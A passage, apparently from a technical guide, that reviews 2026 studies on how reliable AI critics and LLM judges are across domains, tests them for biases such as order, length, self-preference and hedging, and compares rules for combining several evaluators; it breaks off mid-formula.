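The easiest test is to hold out a whole domain. For example, the developer calibrates the critic on mathematics and physics, then measures its TPR and TNR on biology questions with known answers. The threshold should also come from mathematics and physics, because a task without answers has no labels for choosing a new one. If the critic does worse on biology, the questions may be harder, so the developer should run a strong general model on both sets. If that model's score falls by a similar amount, the critic's drop probably reflects harder questions rather than a failure to transfer.

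Developers can test a critic on tasks without known answers by planting errors. They take an argument that experts accept, make one damaging change, and give the critic both versions. In a forecast that a bridge will last thirty years, the change could be a traffic figure that contradicts the cited survey, or the removal of the step that deals with corrosion. The critic should accept the original and reject the altered version. But this test only covers faults that people think to plant, and a model's own mistakes may be more persuasive.

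Experts therefore also need to grade a sample of the model's real output, including work that the critic accepted. At least two experts should grade each item independently, since how often they agree shows how often to expect a critic to agree with them.

These tests need repeating when the reasoning model improves. Suppose a critic catches 95 percent of obvious flaws and 57.5 percent of subtle ones. If 60 percent of a model's flawed solutions have obvious flaws, the critic's TNR is 0.80. If only 10 percent of the next model's flawed solutions have obvious flaws, the same critic's TNR falls to 0.61.

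### From mathematics to science and logic

*LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 process reward models and 11 prompted general models on reasoning outside mathematics. Most of the process reward models were trained only on mathematics. The benchmark has 3,595 step-by-step solutions in nine fields: biology, physics, chemistry, computer science, and deductive, inductive, abductive (working back from an observation to its cause), analogical and mixed reasoning. Fifteen models wrote the solutions, about half of which contain an error.

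Three annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, along with the type and cause of the error. When they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could revise their labels, for up to two rounds. The researchers kept labels that at least two annotators supported. They discarded about 15 percent of the solutions, including all those without a majority, so the benchmark leaves out the most disputed cases. All three annotators agreed on 76.4 percent of the remaining solutions.

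The critic's task and the F1 score are the same as in ProcessBench. The table gives averages over the nine fields, with the general models' extended thinking turned off.

| Critic | ProcessBench F1 | LSR-Ben F1 | First error located | Sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 | 18% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 27% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 50.1 | 40% | 69% |
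| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 55.4 | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 63.8 | 51% | 87% |

Every critic in the table did worse outside mathematics. Length may explain part of the drop, since LSR-Ben solutions average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, so there are more places to look for an error. But the mathematics-trained critics dropped much further than the others. The larger one trailed Gemini 3.8 Flash by 5 points on mathematics and by 26 on LSR-Ben.

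A badly placed threshold doesn't explain this. For Universal-PRM-7B, another critic trained on mathematics, the researchers chose a new threshold in each field using 40 labelled solutions. Its F1 was still 28.7, compared with 77.8 on ProcessBench. Its scores evidently don't separate good steps from bad ones well enough in the new fields, and recalibrating them can't fix that.

Sun and colleagues conclude that trained critics tend to overlook errors and that general models tend to over-report them. The next table compares the four best critics of each kind.

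| Critics | Flawed solutions: objected to an earlier step | Flawed solutions: missed the first error | Sound solutions: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four best trained critics | 22.7% | 52.7% | 38% |
| Four best general models | 28.6% | 26.6% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 41.7% | 18.1% | 31% |

The trained critics clearly missed more errors than the general models did. The evidence that the general models over-reported errors is narrower, because it comes only from flawed solutions, where they more often objected to a step before the one the annotators marked. On sound solutions, they raised fewer false alarms than the trained critics.

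F1 also understates how useful these critics are for accepting or rejecting a solution. GPT-5.5 named the right step in about 40 percent of the flawed solutions and an earlier step in about 42 percent, so it rejected at least about 82 percent of them. But someone relying on it to repair the solutions would often have started at the wrong step.

GPT-5.5's scores varied widely between fields.

| Field | First error located | Sound solutions accepted | F1 | F1 with extended thinking |
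|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 37.2% | 64.9% | 47.3 | 58.1 |
| Physics | 41.3% | 72.8% | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| Chemistry | 30.8% | 75.2% | 43.7 | 52.1 |
| Computer science | 49.2% | 67.7% | 57.0 | 62.3 |
| Abductive | 40.0% | 71.3% | 54.4 | 69.7 |
| Analogical | 26.3% | 73.0% | 38.6 | 40.7 |
| Mixed | 54.3% | 68.5% | 60.6 | 63.0 |
| Deductive | 25.7% | 56.0% | 35.2 | 43.0 |
| Inductive | 52.5% | 73.2% | 61.1 | 73.8 |
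| Average | 39.7% | 69.2% | 50.1 | 58.9 |

The abductive F1 is given as 54.4, but its two components give 51.2, so one of those figures is probably a misprint. Thinking helped in every field, but only slightly in analogical reasoning. GPT-5.5 did worst on deductive and analogical reasoning, which have the longest solutions (21.1 and 16.6 steps on average), and best on inductive and mixed reasoning, which have the shortest. The differences between fields may therefore reflect solution length as much as subject.

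Every question in LSR-Ben has a known answer, so a critic can still do well by solving each one itself. These results show how well critics carry over to other subjects, but they don't show how well critics do on tasks without known answers.

### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

A proof has no final answer to compare, and giving partial credit requires judging how much each fault matters. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested graders on proofs as part of a study of 20 models. They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each new version, they picked a target grade from 0 to 7 at random, then planted errors to lower the solution to that grade under a marking scheme from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics competitions. Two annotators independently graded the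 resulting 48 solutions.

The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A four-point disagreement therefore counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. They gave the same grade 58 percent of the time and came within one point of each other 85 percent of the time.

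No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53. Critics normally have neither when they grade work that cannot be checked. The researchers attribute the drop to critics having to derive a correct solution before grading someone else's, which suggests that their judgment depends partly on their ability to solve the problem.

To improve the grades, Ospanov and colleagues built an adaptive grader. For each of the eight possible grades, a model writes the best case for awarding it. The same model then rates how fair one of these cases is, from 1 to 5, and the program rescales the rating to lie between 0 and 1. After rating each grade once, the program chooses which to rate next by finding the highest value of

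average rating + *c* × √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*)

Here *t* is the current round, *n* is the number of times the model has rated that grade, and *c*, which the researchers set to 0.25, controls how much the program favours grades with few ratings. Suppose that in round 12 a grade of 5 has three ratings averaging 0.7, and a grade of 2 has a single rating of 0.5. Their values are 1.02 and 1.06, so the program has the model rate the grade of 2 again in case its one rating was misleading. This concentrates the computation on plausible or uncertain grades.

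The table compares the adaptive grader with a majority vote over 16 grades from ProofGrader, an earlier set of grading instructions. The figures are kappas against the human grades.

| Model | Majority vote | Adaptive grader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The paper's headline gain of 26.4 percent matches the average of the four relative improvements. The best grader didn't improve, so the method mainly helped weaker graders catch up. The method also needs the reference solution and marking scheme, so it can't be used on work that has neither.

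With 48 solutions to six public problems, small differences between models mean little. The graders' kappas were 0.07 higher on average when a language model planted the errors than when people did, so a developer who relies on machine-planted errors may overestimate the critic.

### Research mathematics and limited expert review

Mathematics research papers are a harder test than competition proofs. Barkallah and colleagues tested their method, which rewrites a proof as separate modules before checking it, on competition proofs and on 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs per item, the method found about 90 percent of the wrong steps in the competition proofs but only about 60 percent of the errors in the papers. It also reported several errors per paper that were not among the known ones, though some of these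 could be real mistakes that the papers' authors never disclosed.

Barkallah and colleagues then used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. This time the critic had to explain each error as well as locate it. In a single run it found 66 percent of the errors, compared with 54 percent for the same model prompted directly. About three-quarters of the reports were correct with either method. They kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, so borderline cases are missing here as well.

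If a critic misses a third of the errors, experts still have to read what it accepts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* asks how much of their time a critic can save when valid solutions are rare and losing one is costly. It limits the share of valid solutions that the critic may reject, then looks for the highest TNR within that limit. If a proportion *p* of the candidates are valid, the number that experts must read for each valid one they find is

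1 + (1 − *p*) × (1 − TNR) ÷ (*p* × TPR)

In the paper's method, one model looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in smaller parts of it, and another checks each one. The critic rejects a proof only if the second model confirms an error serious enough to invalidate it. The next table compares this method with a vote among 16 judgments of the whole proof. Both use the open model gpt-oss-120b and reject at most 5 percent of valid proofs. The last column applies the formula, assuming that 5 percent of candidates are valid.

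| Proofs | Method | TNR | Proofs read per valid one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | Vote | 0.38 | 13.3 |
| Putnam competition | Propose and check | 0.70 | 6.9 |
| Research problems | Vote | 0.36 | 13.8 |
| Research problems | Propose and check | 0.58 | 9.4 |

The saving is substantial in both cases but smaller on research problems. These figures are best-case because the researchers chose each rejection threshold using the same proofs on which they measured the true negative rate.

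With stronger closed models, the method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints tested. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after correction. Critics can therefore already find real errors in frontier research. But the results omit the numbers of false reports and missed errors, so they don't provide a TPR or a TNR.

### Is criticising easier than solving?

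A critic may be reliable on tasks it couldn't solve itself. The usual argument is that a solver has to find a complete path to the answer, while a critic needs to find only one fault. Checking a fault someone else has pointed out is easier still. For example, a person who could never have written a fifty-page proof may be able to confirm that a counterexample refutes one of its lemmas.

But to accept a proof, a critic has to rule out a fault in every step and check that no step is missing. It also needs the relevant knowledge. A critic that computes a triangle's area as base times height can't solve the paint problem or find the error in the solution. In LSR-Ben, the four best trained critics missed 67 percent of the first errors that came from false background knowledge, compared with 51 percent of those that contradicted the question.

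*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers what looks like strong evidence that criticism is easier than answering. Eight models wrote mathematics questions and answered one another's. The model that wrote a question could accept an answer or claim a specific error, and the two models could then debate the claim. A panel of the other models ruled on it, and people decided the cases where the panel wasn't unanimous. In a later analysis, the researchers used a much stronger model, GPT-5.4 at high effort, as the reference. Judged against that reference, GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7 percent of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques matched the reference 95.3 percent of the time. Across all eight models, the share of correct answers ranged from 16 to 99 percent, while agreement with the reference on critiques ranged from 88 to 96 percent.

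The base rate makes GPT-3.5's 95.3 percent agreement much less impressive. In the main experiment, the panel was unanimous on 576 claims of error and upheld 566 of them. A judge that upheld every claim without reading it would have matched 98 percent of those rulings. If the critiques in the later analysis were similar, GPT-3.5's agreement shows very little skill. Judges could also read the debates, in which the answerer sometimes admitted the mistake. In one published example, GPT-3.5 noted such an admission and still ruled for the answerer.

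Another weakness is that the reference labels come from a language model, which may make the same mistakes as the weaker models. A better test would use equal numbers of true and false claims of error, labeled by experts or proof checkers.

Marro and colleagues also provide a way to detect missed errors without an answer key. If two answers to the same question contradict each other and both survive criticism, at least one is wrong. GPT-5.4 judged 4.2 percent of the pairs of surviving answers to be incompatible. The rate was 14.5 to 18.3 percent for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4 percent for pairs from the four strongest models. This method can't reveal an error that both answers share.

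There is better support for the narrower claim that checking a proposed error is easier than judging a whole argument. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* compares the two tasks on research-level proofs, using the same model for both. It measures performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5, whatever the base rate. The model scored 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging proposed errors. However, checking proposed errors cannot catch an error that no person or model has proposed.

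*AudioProcessBench* compares answering skill and critic skill in six models that reason about sound recordings. The two were positively related, but answering skill was an unreliable guide to critic skill, which suggests that they don't depend on exactly the same ability. The two strongest open models were good at both. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was relatively good at answering, yet it scored 42.1 as a critic, behind its smaller 3B version (46.4) and not far above random guessing (37.2). Two small Gemma models were only moderate at answering but scored about 50 as critics.

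Developers should therefore measure a model's skill as a critic directly rather than infer it from benchmarks of how well the model answers questions. The limits of a critic's own knowledge may still affect its judgments. Six models judged both their own reasoning and other models' reasoning, and four of them were worse at judging their own, perhaps because the assumptions that led to a mistake also made it harder to notice.

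### Training on one kind of task and testing on another

Transfer experiments train a model on one kind of task and measure what changes on another. In *One-Sided Verification*, the researchers used competition proofs to train the model that checks proposed errors. With at most 5 percent of valid proofs rejected, the share of flawed proofs the critic rejected (its TNR) rose from 0.70 to 0.90 on the Putnam proofs, which are close to the training data, but only from 0.58 to 0.62 on the research problems.

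Training a critic on more varied material can help. VersaPRM, an 8-billion-parameter critic trained on several domains, scored only 51.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but it led on LSR-Ben by 34.1 to 26.5. Its advantage was uneven, with an F1 of 54.2 on analogies and 11.3 on deductive reasoning. Adding Pisano and Navigli's planning problems to mathematical training data produced a smaller improvement, with an LSR-Ben average of 28.8. VersaPRM would have looked worse on mathematics alone, so a developer shouldn't choose a critic for other subjects by its ProcessBench score.

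Training a grader on planted errors helped much more when it had a marking scheme than when it didn't, even though the task was the same. Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on machine-planted errors, using training examples both with and without a marking scheme. The model's kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35 with the scheme and from 0.06 to 0.07 without it.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained a reasoner instead of a critic, but they included a test of criticism by asking whether some solutions with correct answers are better training examples than others. One of their scores favours solutions in which the model's uncertainty about the next word changes smoothly from word to word but varies widely over the whole text. In training on correct solutions to past problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, they gave more weight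 to those that scored well. Average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks was 1.93 points higher than with equal weights, with a 95 percent interval of 0.44 to 3.44.

A separate language-model judge rated the solutions selected with the same score slightly worse than randomly chosen correct ones. A solution's value as a training example evidently differs from the quality rating a judge gives it.

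In another experiment, Gwak and Ritter trained the model on 30 AIME problems without using the answers. They rewarded it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts and added a small bonus based on the score. They report gains of 1.24 points in judging whether other solutions were correct and 0.76 points on a test of scientific research tasks, with no training on either. These small gains, from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, are weak evidence that practice on mathematics improves criticism, and they don't show that a critic's calibration carries over.

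### How far carry-over goes

Strong general models find many errors in science questions, logic puzzles and research proofs, but less reliably than in competition mathematics. Small critics trained only on mathematics lose most of their ability to locate errors when used on other subjects. A developer cannot assume that the error rates measured on mathematics will hold elsewhere for either kind of critic.

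There is almost no evidence on how critics perform on tasks where experts themselves can't settle the answer. None of these experiments covers long-range forecasts, policy analysis, legal argument or engineering judgments like the one about the bridge. Marro and colleagues warn against extending their method to fields where errors have no short, checkable demonstration, and list ethical reasoning, creative writing and policy analysis as open questions. The closest test is Wang and colleagues' experiment on creative writing, where training critics to match human reasons brought little improvement.

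To test a critic on tasks whose answers cannot be checked, a developer will have to plant errors in the reasoning and pay experts to grade a sample. Until the results are available, the critic's list of specific faults is more useful than its overall score, because a person can check each fault but doesn't yet know how often a score of 9 out of 10 is right.

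## Testing a single evaluator for bias

A bias test changes something that shouldn't affect an evaluator's verdict, such as the order of two answers, and counts how many verdicts change. It differs from planting an error in an argument, which tests whether a critic notices a change that matters. Developers should test each evaluator for bias before combining several, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they share.

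### Designing a bias test

Some verdicts change even when an evaluator reads the same text twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent each original comparison twice and calculated

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repetition

The cue is whatever the test adds or alters. If padding changes 14 percent of verdicts and repetition changes 9 percent, the excess is 5 percentage points. Under this test, an effect counts as a bias only if the lower end of its 95 percent interval is above 5 points.

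A bias test has to put the cue on both good and bad answers, because evaluators may reward it or punish it. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to answers and tested eight models that return a probability for each option instead of text. The median model's accuracy rose from 66 to 81 percent when the worse answer had the citation, and fell to 41 percent when the better one did. If the citations had appeared only on worse answers, this bias would have looked like an improvement in accuracy.

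The change must also not affect the quality of the answer. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) checked this with human raters, whose scores stayed nearly the same when the researchers added markers such as a claimed majority opinion.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates bias from ordinary mistakes by counting only the verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it. But it doesn't subtract the verdicts that would flip if the same evaluation were simply repeated, so an inconsistent evaluator can look more biased than it is.

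| Bias | Change or comparison | Sign of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Order of presentation | Swap the two answers | A different answer wins |
| Length | Add sentences with no content | The padded answer does better or worse |
| Own or related outputs | Compare verdicts with outside reference labels | Flawed work from the same model family passes more often |
| Deference to confident wording | Add "undoubtedly" | The argument passes more often |
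| Penalty for hedged wording | Add "I'm not entirely sure, but" | The argument passes less often |

A general tendency to accept flawed work is a bias too, but the TNR reveals it without any altered text.

### Order of presentation

The swap test is for evaluators that compare two answers. A critic that reads one solution at a time has no order to swap.

If the evaluator can call a tie, there are two ways to count the verdicts that change when the order is swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) separates full reversals from pairs where the judge calls a tie in only one order. If 10 out of 100 pairs are reversals and 12 are ties in only one order, the reversal rate is 10 percent, but the order affected the verdict on 22 percent of pairs.

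Recent judges did well on this test in Lukassen and colleagues' study. The excess was at most 6 points for five 2026 language models, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. Rates were much higher on other tasks. When four judges had to choose between two summaries, with no ties allowed, swapping the order changed the winner in 24 to 53 percent of pairs. Eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot replies, had an average error of 31 percent after a swap.

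Part of the difference may come from how close the answers are. Across most of their tests on the models that return probabilities, Lukassen and colleagues found that cues changed 30 percent of verdicts given with less than 60 percent confidence, but only 3 percent of those given with more than 90 percent. A developer therefore needs to run the swap test on pairs like those the evaluator will judge.

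The direction of the bias also matters. *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 pairs of summaries for which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first in only one.

Repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that almost always repeated their own verdicts. But when each pair appeared in both orders, the first position's share of wins was 19 percentage points from an even split for Qwen and 12.5 for Gemini.

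Asking the evaluator in both orders and averaging the results removes the order bias, but takes twice as many queries. Telling the evaluator to ignore the order is not enough, since Lukassen and colleagues' prompts already did this and the bias remained.

### Length

To test for length bias, a developer can pad an answer with text that adds nothing, such as a restatement of the problem. Judges from the time of Zheng and colleagues' study tended to score longer answers higher, but several newer evaluators score them lower. All five 2026 language models in Lukassen and colleagues' study showed a bias when the better answer was padded.

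In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in reward models, which give each response a single score for use in training. They paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with short and long versions of the right answers, which averaged 171 and 477 words. An older model picked the right answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to prevent a preference for length, picked the right answer less often when it was long. A model with this bias against length would penalize the wordy proofs that Petrov and colleagues got from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

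Norman and colleagues report a much smaller effect. For each of their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But a correlation across ordinary answers can be close to zero if a judge rewards extra length in some cases and punishes it in others, so this measure doesn't replace the padding test.

### A model's own outputs and those of its relatives

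If a model gives its own solutions higher scores than other models' solutions, it may be biased, or its solutions may be better. Reference labels from outside the model can separate the two explanations. Suppose a critic accepts 92 percent of sound solutions whoever wrote them, but accepts 30 of 100 flawed solutions from its own model family and 20 of 100 from other families. Better solutions can't explain that gap, because all 200 are flawed. The flaws in the two groups should also be equally hard to find, since one family's mistakes may be unusually subtle.

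In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), most judges gave their own selections higher average scores when authorship was hidden. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for selection quality and each judge's strictness. Authorship labels did bias the scores, even when the labels were false. Most often, judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

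Hiding the names is a sensible precaution, but the writing style may still reveal the source. Fein and colleagues found weak correlations, averaging about 0.1, between rewards and how typical a text was of a particular model. For some models, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) took its reference labels from three language models, which may share some of the preferences being tested. Verifiable tasks avoid this problem, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses them as a way to separate harmful self-preference from real quality.

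### Confident and hedged wording

The most detailed test of hedging is *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which used 2,000 answers to factual questions. People had marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers added confident phrases to one copy of each answer and hedges to another, without changing the facts. The judges also received a reference answer, so the task didn't depend on their own factual knowledge. The table shows some results, in percent, for answers written by GPT-4.

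| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | Right answers accepted: hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain | Wrong answers rejected: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 88.5 |

Hedging made the first two judges reject more answers of both kinds, while GPT-4-turbo rejected slightly fewer. It hardly affected human judges, whose accuracy was 87.3 percent on plain answers and 87.0 percent on hedged ones. Confident phrases didn't generally make judges accept more answers. GPT-4o accepted 91.2 percent of right answers when they were worded confidently, slightly fewer than when they were worded plainly.

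Newer judges do better on a related test. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, reworded wrong answers to sound assertive and right answers to sound hesitant, then asked three judges to choose between them. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 99.0 percent of the time, gpt-oss-120b 92.4 percent and Gemma 4 26B 92.8 percent. Warning the judge about confident wording raised the two lower scores to about 96 percent. Because the test changes both answers at once, a developer can't tell from it whether a judge defers to confidence or penalises hedging. Changing one answer at a time would separate the two.

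The presence of an explanation can influence a judge more than its tone does. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on wrong answers with and without a supporting explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.7 points, and deliberately persuasive ones lowered it by 12.5. Critics of reasoning nearly always read an explanation, so removing words like "undoubtedly" won't protect them from a plausible but false argument.

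One defence is to make the judge collect evidence before it chooses. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had the judge write notes on each candidate with quotations from the source, then score from those notes without changing them. This made its verdicts less sensitive to irrelevant cues than they were with ordinary prompting.

### What hedging means for scoring calibration

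Whether a reaction to hedging is a bias depends on the purpose of the score. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a proof doesn't make any step less valid, so a soundness score should stay the same. A score for the reasoner's calibration should change, because doubt is appropriate when an answer is wrong. Fein and colleagues propose this order for a reward model that can do the task, from best to worst:

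1. a right answer stated directly
2. a right answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
4. a wrong answer stated directly

All five reward models tested tended to rank the fourth above the third. Hedging the right answer also made them an average of 22.6 percent less accurate at choosing it over a wrong one. Another test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how closely each model's preferred level tracked correctness. The correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.35, so a reasoner trained with these rewards would learn little about when to express doubt.

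An evaluator may penalize hedging because of its training data. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey, describes earlier reward models that gave negative scores to hedged statements, and suggests that the human preferences used to train them were biased against uncertainty. People can ignore a hedge when marking an answer right or wrong and still prefer a confident reply when choosing the one they like better.

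A developer therefore shouldn't ask a critic for one overall impression of how well calibrated an answer is. It is safer to separate the judgments:

1. Remove the expressions of confidence and have the critic judge the reasoning, or check the answer against a key.
2. Record the confidence that the reasoner stated, preferably as a number. If it used only words, a separate evaluator can translate them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has language models do this on a scale from 0 to 100, with instructions to ignore whether the statement is true.
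3. Compare the stated confidence with the outcomes over many answers, using the Brier score.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also uses AUROC, to check that right answers tend to get higher stated confidence than wrong ones. The third step is possible only on tasks with known answers.

### How two biases can hide each other

Suppose a critic judges 100 sound and 100 flawed solutions. With plain wording, it is right about 80 of each. The developer then rewrites half of each group confidently and half with hedges. The critic defers to confident wording and penalises hedging, so its correct verdicts change as follows:

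| Solutions | Number | Correct verdicts, plain wording | Correct verdicts, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, confident | 50 | 40 | 48 |
| Sound, hedged | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Flawed, confident | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Flawed, hedged | 50 | 40 | 48 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 160 |

Accuracy is 80 percent in both cases, and the TPR and TNR are both still 0.80, so the bias shows up only when the results are broken down by wording. If one model wrote all the confident solutions and another wrote all the hedged ones, the critic would accept 66 percent of the first model's solutions and 34 percent of the second's, although half of each model's solutions are sound.

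An average can also hide a single bias. In the 2024 experiment, hedging halved Llama-3-8B's acceptance of right answers and nearly doubled its rejection of wrong ones. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen only from 70.9 to 67.5 percent.

Irrelevant cues can still mislead an evaluator that is accurate on ordinary answers. Zhou and colleagues tested two reward models that were both about 83 percent accurate before the cues were introduced. The cues turned 11.4 percent of one model's correct verdicts into mistakes and 23.3 percent of the other's.

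### When only the evaluator changes

Suppose a critic accepts 75 percent of a model's solutions, and its replacement accepts 62 percent of the same ones. If 60 percent are sound, differences in the two critics' error rates can account for the whole drop:

- old critic, with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.55: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75
- new critic, with a TPR of 0.93 and a TNR of 0.85: 0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.62

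Replacing a critic can lower the acceptance rate even when the solutions are no worse, because the new critic may accept fewer of the flawed ones. The new critic may also have different biases, do better on some subjects and worse on others, or write replies that the scoring program can't parse. The acceptance rate alone can't show which of these caused the change.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) examined the effect of replacing one judge model with another, using eight judges and four datasets. Four judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax M2. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0 percent of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts, compared with 11.7 to 14.7 percent of the MiniMax models'. Padding bias was 0.547 for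 the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. These comparisons are between different model families, so they don't show what upgrading a particular judge would achieve.

Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring versions within each family using McNemar's test. The test uses only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and checks whether they favour one version by more than chance would explain. Suppose that, on 1,000 items, a new version corrects 40 of the old one's mistakes and makes 30 new ones. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 28 percent of the time.

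Only 2 of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable gain after correction for multiple tests. Both came from increasing model size from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3 to 61.7 percent. No MiniMax release differed from the next by more than 2.2 points. Small improvements could have gone undetected because LLMBar has only 419 examples, but a newer version is not enough reason to expect a better judge.

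The best judge also depended on the dataset. Norman and colleagues found the same with their 21 judges. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on one benchmark and 20th on another. Before replacing a critic, a developer should run the old and new critics on the same labelled solutions from the task they will score. If a chart shows scores from before and after the change, the developer should rescore the older solutions with the new critic or start a new line on the chart.

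### What a report of critic scores must state

Yang and colleagues recommend an audit trail for reports that use language models as judges. The next table shows a version adapted for a critic, with example entries for 1,000 solutions.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact model name, its release and the dates of the runs |
| Prompt and settings | The full prompt, the sampling settings, and whether the critic saw a reference solution |
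| Items dropped | 12 solutions that exceeded the length limit |
| Parsing failures | 18 replies with no readable score after one retry, left out of the results |
| Bias tests | Hedging lowered acceptance of 200 sound solutions from 92 to 84 percent; repetition changed 2 percent of verdicts |
| Uncertainty | 679 of 970 solutions accepted, or 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 67 to 73 percent |

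The 30 missing solutions could change the result slightly. The critic would have accepted 67.9 percent of the 1,000 if it had rejected all 30, and 70.9 percent if it had accepted them all. Readers can calculate this range only if a report gives the number of missing items.

The rule for handling unreadable replies can also affect the results. In a separate experiment with debates between judges, Yang and colleagues' program recorded an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A. The program didn't log how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the change in accuracy came from the debate.

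If the report gives the critic's agreement with people, it should include a figure corrected for chance, such as kappa. On one benchmark in Norman and colleagues' study, 85 percent agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48.

The interval in the table covers only the acceptance rate. If the report also estimates the share of sound solutions, it must state the critic's TPR and TNR on similar work and the number of labelled solutions used to measure each.

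## Choosing a rule for combining evaluators

A panel needs a rule for turning several verdicts on a solution into one decision, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of evaluators. One rule can catch three-quarters of the flawed solutions while another, applied to the same five verdicts on each solution, can catch only a tenth.

### How the rules work

Averaging accepts a solution if the mean of the evaluators' scores reaches a threshold. Majority vote accepts a solution if more than half of the evaluators accept it, and unanimity requires all of them to. A veto rule rejects a solution once a set number of evaluators reject it. A three-way rule accepts clearly sound solutions, rejects clearly unsound ones and refers the rest to a person.

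If the verdicts are yes or no, most of these rules reject a solution when at least *v* of the *n* evaluators reject it, and they differ only in *v*. In a panel of five, requiring unanimous acceptance means *v* = 1, and majority vote means *v* = 3. Averaging the verdicts, counting each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0, gives the same results. A mean of at least 0.5 requires three acceptances, and a mean of at least 0.9 requires five.

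With graded scores, one extreme score can change the average. Suppose four evaluators give a proof 9 out of 10 and the fifth gives it 1. The mean is 7.4 and the median is 9. In *RoPoLL* (2026), Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show that one faulty evaluator can bias a plain average without limit. A fixed scale limits the bias, but on a scale from 0 to 10 one evaluator can still shift the average of five by up to 2 points. They propose a more robust way to combine scores, which assumes that faulty evaluators are a minority. That assumption fails when most of a panel is too lenient. In the example, the evaluator who gave the proof a 1 may be the only one who noticed a false lemma, and the median would ignore that score.

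### Five lenient evaluators

Suppose five evaluators make independent errors, and each has a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, like the lenient critic in the calibration examples. If the panel rejects a solution when at least *v* of its *n* members do, its rates are

panel TPR = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × (1 − TPR)^*k* × TPR^(*n* − *k*), for *k* from 0 to *v* − 1

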